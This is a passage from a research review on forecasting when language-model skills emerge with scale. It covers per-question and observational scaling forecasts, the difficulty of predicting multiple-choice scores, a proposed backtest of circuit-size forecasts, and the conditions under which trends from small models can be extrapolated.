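Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the largest, 1.6 times that size, would perform. In the most accurate version of the method, they fitted a separate curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones. For one series, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval, a programming test, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That relative error of 0.05% was the smallest of four. The others were 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, the last on a task of guessing film titles from emoji. Fitting a single curve to each whole test gave errors of about 9% to 21%.

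No success rate exceeded 6%, even in the largest model. The study therefore shows that very low success rates can grow predictably, but it did not follow a skill to the point where a model performs it reliably. The method also does not work on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing hides the small improvements it is meant to detect.

Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, and on five of them success grew faster than the formula allows. They fitted these curves after the fact rather than predicting them. They suggest that a model may have several circuits for the same task, each improving at its own rate, and that the best one largely determines the success rate. A circuit that starts badly but improves quickly can overtake the others as models grow, which makes the curve steeper. The evidence for this is thin, since a curve for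 two circuits has twice as many adjustable constants and should fit better anyway. If the explanation is right, circuit forecasts could also fail, because the circuit that researchers measure in small models may not be the one that gives larger models the skill.

**Scores on other benchmarks.** Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training their own. They reduced each model's scores on eight common benchmarks to three principal components (weighted combinations of the scores), which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from these components.

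For most tasks, they fitted the curve on the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks in the table, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the weaker models already did well. The table gives the root mean squared error of the predicted accuracy on the stronger models.

| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from benchmark scores |
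|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas as predictions for future models. About four months later, they tested the formulas on 20 new models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the predictions held up well. Forecasts from model size alone were much worse, as they show in an appendix, probably because model families differ so much in training data and design.

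The method's main limitation here is that it requires the stronger model's scores on the eight benchmarks, so that model must already exist. To forecast an untrained model, researchers would first have to predict those scores. They may be able to do so within one model family, where the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, but this adds another source of error.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 models. Some of the methods use a principal component of benchmark scores. The paper's own forecasts of AI agents use a method that predicts a model's rating in human comparisons from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. These forecasts give a date rather than a model size.

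*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models to predict how accuracy will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. It is a strong baseline, but an average over many tasks is little evidence of how well it predicts skills that have yet to appear. One of its inputs is the accuracy curve so far, which is nearly flat for such skills.

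### Why task scores are hard to predict

A circuit forecast has to predict a task score, and task scores follow less regular trends than loss does. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced part of the difficulty of predicting these scores to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into accuracy. They measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

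Scoring started with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer among all possible continuations. On a set of science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, which left only about 40% of the questions with a correlation that high. Converting the result to accuracy, which depends only on which option has the highest probability, weakened the relationship further.

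The second step makes the score hard to forecast because it brings in the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 2% to 4% as a model grows, but that of one wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the larger model chooses the wrong option even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before. A forecaster would need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and these can go up or down with scale. A smoother score, the Brier score, did not solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

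The trend may also be irregular for other reasons. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task performance depends on loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

The same task can show different trends in two studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho found a clean trend on a test of common-sense questions in one set of models and an irregular trend in another, where the test had fewer answer options, among other differences. A true-or-false test seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

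A circuit could form at the predicted model size while accuracy stays flat because another part of the model raises the probability of a wrong option. A test of the forecast should therefore use tasks with open-ended answers where possible, and record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. If the forecast fails, researchers can then see whether the circuit formed later than predicted or the accuracy score did not reflect it.

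### A concrete backtest

Existing models are poorly suited to backtesting a forecast, because few skills with measured circuits emerge within one public model family. Researchers would do better to train a new family, using the same data sources and the same rule for choosing the number of layers and heads at every size. For example, they could fit the forecast on models with 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters, then test it on models with 512 million, 1 billion and 2 billion.

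Each size needs several training runs because of the random variation that Baherwani and colleagues found. Repeating the small runs takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, ten runs at each small size and five at each large one would take a little over 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with the small models accounting for less than 3% of that. Researchers could test the large models on their answers alone, so they would need to search for circuits only in the small ones.

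The training text should contain exercises for about 70 artificial skills, each at a fixed frequency. Researchers would use around 20 to develop the method and another 20 to test it. At least 30 more would be negatives, skills the models cannot learn. Researchers should keep closely related skills in the same group, because skills such as seven-digit and eight-digit addition would probably succeed or fail together. The test skills must be absent from every run of the small models, but the small models should be able to do easier versions of them.

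The test would proceed as follows:

1. Using the development skills, researchers choose the circuit search, the sufficiency threshold, the curve and the width of the interval. For these skills, they may look at the scores of the larger models.
2. They freeze every choice and apply the same rule to the test skills and the negatives, without knowing which are which. For each one, they record a forecast emergence scale, a 90% interval and the probability that the skill appears by 2 billion parameters.
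3. They deposit the forecasts with an independent body.
4. Somebody else measures the skills in the larger models and scores the forecasts once.

Some negatives can be simple, such as exercises with random answers, but others should be traps like Howe's. For instance, researchers could include many exercises that reward features for carrying digits, but assign random answers to all the long sums. The carrying features would then grow with model size while long addition remained impossible to learn, and a method that only counted those features would wrongly forecast the skill. A skill that would appear in a model with 5 billion parameters is not a negative, and the test cannot yet show whether a forecast of 5 billion was right.

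**Error.** The true emergence scale is the model size at which half the training runs pass the criterion, which researchers can estimate by interpolating between the sizes tested. The error is the number of doublings between the forecast and the true value:

error = |log₂(forecast size / true size)|.

A forecast of 1 billion parameters for a skill that appears at 2 billion has an error of one doubling. Researchers should report the median and largest errors, and how far each skill's emergence scale lies beyond the largest model in the fit. That distance matters because a forecast made very late can be accurate for that reason alone, as with Howe's loss baseline.

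**Interval coverage.** About 18 of the 20 intervals should contain the true value. If 15 or fewer do, the intervals are probably too narrow. Researchers also need to report the widths, because intervals that include every plausible model size would have perfect coverage.

**False alarms and misses.** A false alarm is a negative to which the forecast gives more than a 50% chance of the skill appearing by 2 billion parameters. If 30 negatives produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and it would take 59 without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. A miss is a probability below 50% for a skill that does appear. The researchers in the memorisation work that Barez and colleagues describe care more about misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, whereas a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. The same reasoning may apply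 to dangerous capabilities, although developers might start to ignore a method that raised too many false alarms.

The test should compare the circuit forecast with other methods that use the same small models and a similar amount of compute, including PassUntil, the emergence law from fine-tuning, and a forecast from each skill's frequency in the training text. It should also include a simpler baseline that assigns every skill the median emergence scale of the development skills. With 20 test skills, the circuit forecast would have to be more accurate than another method on at least 15 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

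Researchers should also repeat the calculation with each skill's circuit sizes replaced by those of an unrelated skill. If the forecasts are just as accurate, the circuit measurements reflect only the general growth of the model.

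## When a trend from small models can be extrapolated

A backtest can show that a forecast works for the models tested, but whether it holds for the next, larger model depends on how that model differs from those used in the fit. Extrapolation is safest when the larger model has the same architecture, uses the same algorithm for the skill, trains on the same data mix with comparable settings, gets the same share of its training signal from the skill, and is only a little larger than the models already measured.

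### Why small models can be informative

Networks of different sizes often solve a task in the same way. For example, Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use the same main steps for indirect object identification. Different model families also learn simple tasks in a similar order.

Induction is the best-documented case. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and added measurements of public models with up to 7 billion. Across this 140-fold range, model size had no significant effect on when in training the induction heads formed.

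Researchers can also use small models to answer design questions. Lourie and colleagues used small-scale experiments to decide where to put normalization layers, which keep a network's activity in a stable range. They found that putting these layers before each block works better as models grow. The field had once taken years to settle this question. They trust qualitative conclusions like this one more than extrapolated numbers, because small errors compound. A forecast of the scale at which a skill emerges is an extrapolated number, so it needs stricter conditions.

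### The architecture stays the same

Circuit size is a count of parts, and the architecture determines which parts exist and what each can do. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Pythia uses standard attention, in which each head computes its own queries (what to look for), keys (what each query is matched against) and values (the information to copy). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Six or seven heads share each set in the models Venkatesh studied.

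Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance on a task by 80%. The factual-recall figures below use only facts that every model in the family could recall.

| Task | Pythia: 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
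| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than size does. Part of this pattern comes from how components are counted, because removing one set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that share it. If we count query heads instead, Qwen2.5 loses more of them than Pythia does on indirect object identification. The difference on induction may disappear too, but the difference on factual recall remains large.

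These numbers count the fewest components whose removal breaks a skill, not the components in the smallest circuit sufficient for it. If a skill depends on a chain of a hundred components, the count is one, because removing any of them breaks it. The two model families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped queries, could isolate the effect of the architecture.

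Whatever the cause, a trend measured in Pythia would give the wrong numbers for Qwen2.5. The skill itself may depend less on architecture than its circuit does. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. The training data determined this relationship, while architecture had little effect, even between transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. Two architectures might therefore gain a skill at about the same loss with circuits of very different sizes. A forecaster who changes architecture would have to remeasure both the required and the allocated size.

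Researchers can check whether an old trend applies to a new design by training a few small models with that design and seeing whether their circuits fit the trend. If they don't, the trend does not apply, but even a design that fits may behave differently at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so a test at the smaller scale would show little of the benefit.

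### The larger model uses the same algorithm

A trend in circuit size describes how large a circuit must be to perform a skill by one particular method. Suppose a small network adds two-digit numbers by memorising every pair. It needs 10,000 entries, and the same method would need a million for three-digit numbers. A network that adds column by column needs only the 100 pairs of single digits and a way to carry. If larger networks switch to adding by column, a forecast based on the memorising network would predict that three-digit addition appears much later than it does.

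Venkatesh's results include a possible change of this kind within one model family. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 (counting from 0), and removing all the attention heads in layer 0 lowers accuracy by 36%. In the two larger models, the most important head is in layer 0, and removing that layer's heads lowers accuracy by 97% and 93%. Factual recall becomes concentrated in a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The most important head for indirect object identification also moves, from the last layer to the first.

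A smooth curve fitted below that size would miss the change. A power law's level and slope would both be estimated from models that use the old arrangement, which give no information about a new one. Suppose three models with 55, 170 and 500 million parameters needed 2, 4 and 8 removals. The curve would fit almost perfectly and predict about 16 at 1.5 billion, where Venkatesh found one removal. The interval around the forecast would not account for the change either, because it reflects scatter among the models already measured.

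The collapse is less certain than Venkatesh's term "phase transition" suggests. Three sizes are too few to show whether the change was abrupt or gradual. The models also differ in depth, with 24 layers in the smallest and 28 in the others. For the smallest model, the paper's text reports eight removals but its results table reports one. If the table is right, the count is one in all three models, and a forecaster who plotted only the count would see no change even though the mechanism moved.

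The bottleneck may do early processing that almost any task needs, not just factual recall. In both larger models, the most important heads for factual recall and for indirect object identification share the same set of keys and values in layer 0. Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers as a control, which does not test this possibility. It could be tested by removing the bottleneck and measuring performance on unrelated tasks.

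Researchers can check for a change of algorithm by recording, at every model size, where the main components sit and how much of the effect comes from the expected heads. They can also test inputs on which two algorithms give different answers. For example, a network that adds by columns can add pairs of numbers missing from its training data, while one that memorised sums fails on them. Warning signs include a sudden shift in depth, a growing contribution from unidentified heads, and a new pattern of errors. These checks can only detect changes within the range of sizes measured. In Qwen2.5, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models share the same arrangement, so a trend fitted only to models above the size where the arrangement changes might be more reliable than one that includes models on both sides.

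### Data and training settings stay the same, or enter the model

Two models of the same size can be at different stages of learning because their developers trained them differently. For induction, Aoyama and colleagues measured this effect precisely enough to write a formula. Let *B* be the number of text sequences in each training update and *C* the number of tokens in each sequence. Induction heads begin to form after about

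*U* = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences of the same length, it gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads forward in updates and delay them in tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the number of tokens is *U* × *B* × *C*, so both the predicted and observed numbers include batch size (*B*) and sequence length (*C*) as factors. Repeating six of the settings with different random seeds gave similar results.

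Ignoring these settings can create a false trend. Suppose a developer trains every model on 200 million tokens, with batches of 16 sequences for the small models and 512 for the large ones. According to the formula, only the small models would form induction heads, and plotting the skill against model size would make it look as if larger models lose it. Real training runs are far longer, but the same could happen with a skill that takes longer to learn.

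The stage of the learning-rate schedule matters too. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. When Lourie and colleagues lowered it before fitting their scaling law for loss, the squared error of the law's predictions on the larger test model fell by 98%. Nobody has measured the effect on circuit sizes, but finished models are safer to use than checkpoints from the middle of training.

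Changing the training text can change the trend, as Lourie and colleagues found in their 2025 review of task scores. The most direct check is to retrain a few of the smallest models with the larger model's data and settings, which takes little compute. If their circuit sizes change, the forecaster must fit a new trend or include the setting in the formula, as Aoyama and colleagues did with batch size. The trend is also less reliable if a circuit is still growing when training ends, since a longer run would give a different size.

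### The skill keeps its share of the training signal

The amount of training data that uses one skill can change while the overall mix stays broadly the same. Huang and colleagues' experiments with inserted tasks showed that a smaller model can learn a skill when it is more common in the data. A larger model trained on extra mathematics may therefore learn addition earlier than the trend from small models implies.

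Counting examples is not enough to check this condition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token from earlier in the sequence came up again (frequency) and how often the same token then followed it as before (reliability). Repeated pairs make up 5% of the text whether frequency is 50% and reliability is 10% or the reverse, but induction heads formed only with 10% frequency and 50% reliability.

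On the boundary the researchers fitted, reliability must be about 2.4 times as high if frequency falls tenfold. A developer could cross such a boundary accidentally, for example by removing duplicated text. Changing the tokenizer could also do this, because splitting words into pieces creates more repeated pairs.

A forecaster should therefore measure how often the skill would help predict the next token, and how often the context determines the answer, in both the small models' training data and the larger model's. Both are hard to measure for natural skills, but related skills offer an indirect check. If early checkpoints show that the larger model learned easier versions of the skill sooner than the small models did, the skill probably helps predict a larger share of tokens in the larger model's data, and the forecast probably puts the skill's arrival too late.

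### The target lies close to the measured range

The further a trend is extrapolated, the more an error in its slope affects the forecast, and the more likely the other conditions are to fail. Forecasts of skills have succeeded only over short distances. Forecasts from fine-tuning reached about two to four times the compute of the best model in the fit, which is about 1.4 to 2 times the parameters if data grows in proportion. The PassUntil forecasts reached 1.6 times the parameters. Lourie and colleagues tested their law for loss at about eight times the largest fitted size, but loss follows a smoother trend than most skills.

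On this evidence, a sensible limit for a circuit forecast is twice the parameter count of the largest measured model, until a backtest supports going further. The invented example earlier exceeds this limit because it predicted emergence at five times the size of the largest measured model. Even a short extrapolation can fail, since the bottleneck in Qwen2.5 appeared within a single threefold increase in size.

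Researchers can test how far a trend can be extrapolated by running backtests over increasing distances, and they should not forecast beyond the distance at which the backtests have succeeded. If the predicted emergence scale rises steadily from 3 to 5 to 8 billion parameters as researchers add larger models to the fit, the curve has the wrong shape, even if it fits the data well each time.

### Parameters, compute or loss

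Parameter count is a natural horizontal axis within one model family because it measures the capacity available for circuits, but it is a poor one across generations of frontier models. Developers improve architectures, data and training methods between generations, so two models of equal size can differ greatly in what they have learned. In a mixture-of-experts model, the count also includes parameters that are inactive on any given token.

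Training compute has a similar problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers total training compute a much weaker guide to capability than pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and stated that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in models' capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the statement, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training.

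A forecaster can't correct for efficiency gains by multiplying compute by a constant, because the correction depends on the scale at which models are compared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency has improved by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers at the frontier of compute, and by far less for smaller developers.

Loss combines the effects of size, data and better algorithms in one number. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, citing results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A circuit forecast could use this assumption in two steps. Researchers would first fit allocated size against loss and find the loss at which allocated size reaches the required size. The developer would then use its own scaling law to work out which model would reach that loss with its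 current training methods, so an improvement in training would change only this second step.

Extrapolating a trend from small models works only if circuit size depends on loss in a consistent way, which it did not in Gao and colleagues' sparse models. Researchers also need to measure loss on the same held-out text for every model. Kaplan points out that developers can change the loss without weakening the final model, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate.

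Converting a forecast in terms of loss into a date also requires a forecast of how fast loss will fall. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from OpenAI's record of its base models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a skill required a further fall of 0.1, it would take about four and a half years to appear at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

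### Post-training and reasoning at run time

Pretraining loss leaves out what happens afterwards. Developers train the finished base model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI models, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
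| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but much higher scores. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but a lower score. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

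The same change is visible in the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

Post-training can produce a skill without enlarging the network, perhaps by strengthening a mechanism that is already partly there. Experiments on Qwen-3 suggest how this might work, since boosting the planning features in middle-sized models made them choose "an" correctly more often. If post-training does something similar, a forecast from base models gives the largest size a model is likely to need for the skill. A smaller model may gain the skill before the forecast predicts it, so there would be no early warning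 if the skill is dangerous.

Reasoning at run time also changes how large a model must be. A circuit that adds one column of digits can add eight columns if the model writes down each result and uses the circuit again. The model then doesn't need a circuit for the whole sum, but it must keep track of the steps and perform each one reliably, because one wrong digit makes the sum wrong. Writing out steps doesn't always make a task easier for a small network, though. In the experiments of Tong and colleagues, the number of parameters needed grew faster with chain length when the network listed every step.

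Models may also differ in how much they gain from extra reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has offered this as a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss trend broke sharply while capability indices did not.

A forecast should state whether it concerns the base model or the model after post-training, and how many tokens the model may write before it answers. To forecast a post-trained model, researchers would have to give every small model the same post-training and token limit, then measure the circuits again. They should also check whether brief fine-tuning brings out the skill in the small models. If it does, a forecast made from the base models alone is probably too late.

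### Which extrapolations the evidence supports

In the table, "reasonable" means only that a forecast is worth recording and testing, because no published study has yet backtested a forecast based on circuit size.

| Judgement | Situation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | A model up to twice the largest measured size, with the same design, data and training settings, and the same algorithm at every measured size | All five conditions hold as far as anyone can check |
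| Reasonable | The order in which simple skills appear in a similar model | The order is similar across several model families |
| Reasonable | When induction heads form under a new batch size or sequence length within the tested range | Aoyama and colleagues' formula covers this case |
| Doubtful | A model five to ten times the largest measured size in the same family | Slope errors grow, and the algorithm may change on the way |
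| Doubtful | The same design with a new mix of data | The skill's share of the training signal may change, and is hard to measure |
| Doubtful | A new design that researchers have tried only in small models | Its effects may appear only at scale |
| Doubtful | A base-model forecast used as the latest size for a post-trained model | Post-training usually adds skills, but nobody has tested the limit |
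| Unsupported | A parameter count for a current frontier model, extrapolated from Pythia | Architecture, data and training methods all differ |
| Unsupported | A required size from one architecture combined with an allocated size from another | The units are not comparable |
| Unsupported | The exact size at which a reasoning model gains a skill, from base models that answer at once | Training and time to reason both change the required size |
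| Unsupported | A skill with no easier version, component or precursor in any small model | There is nothing to measure |
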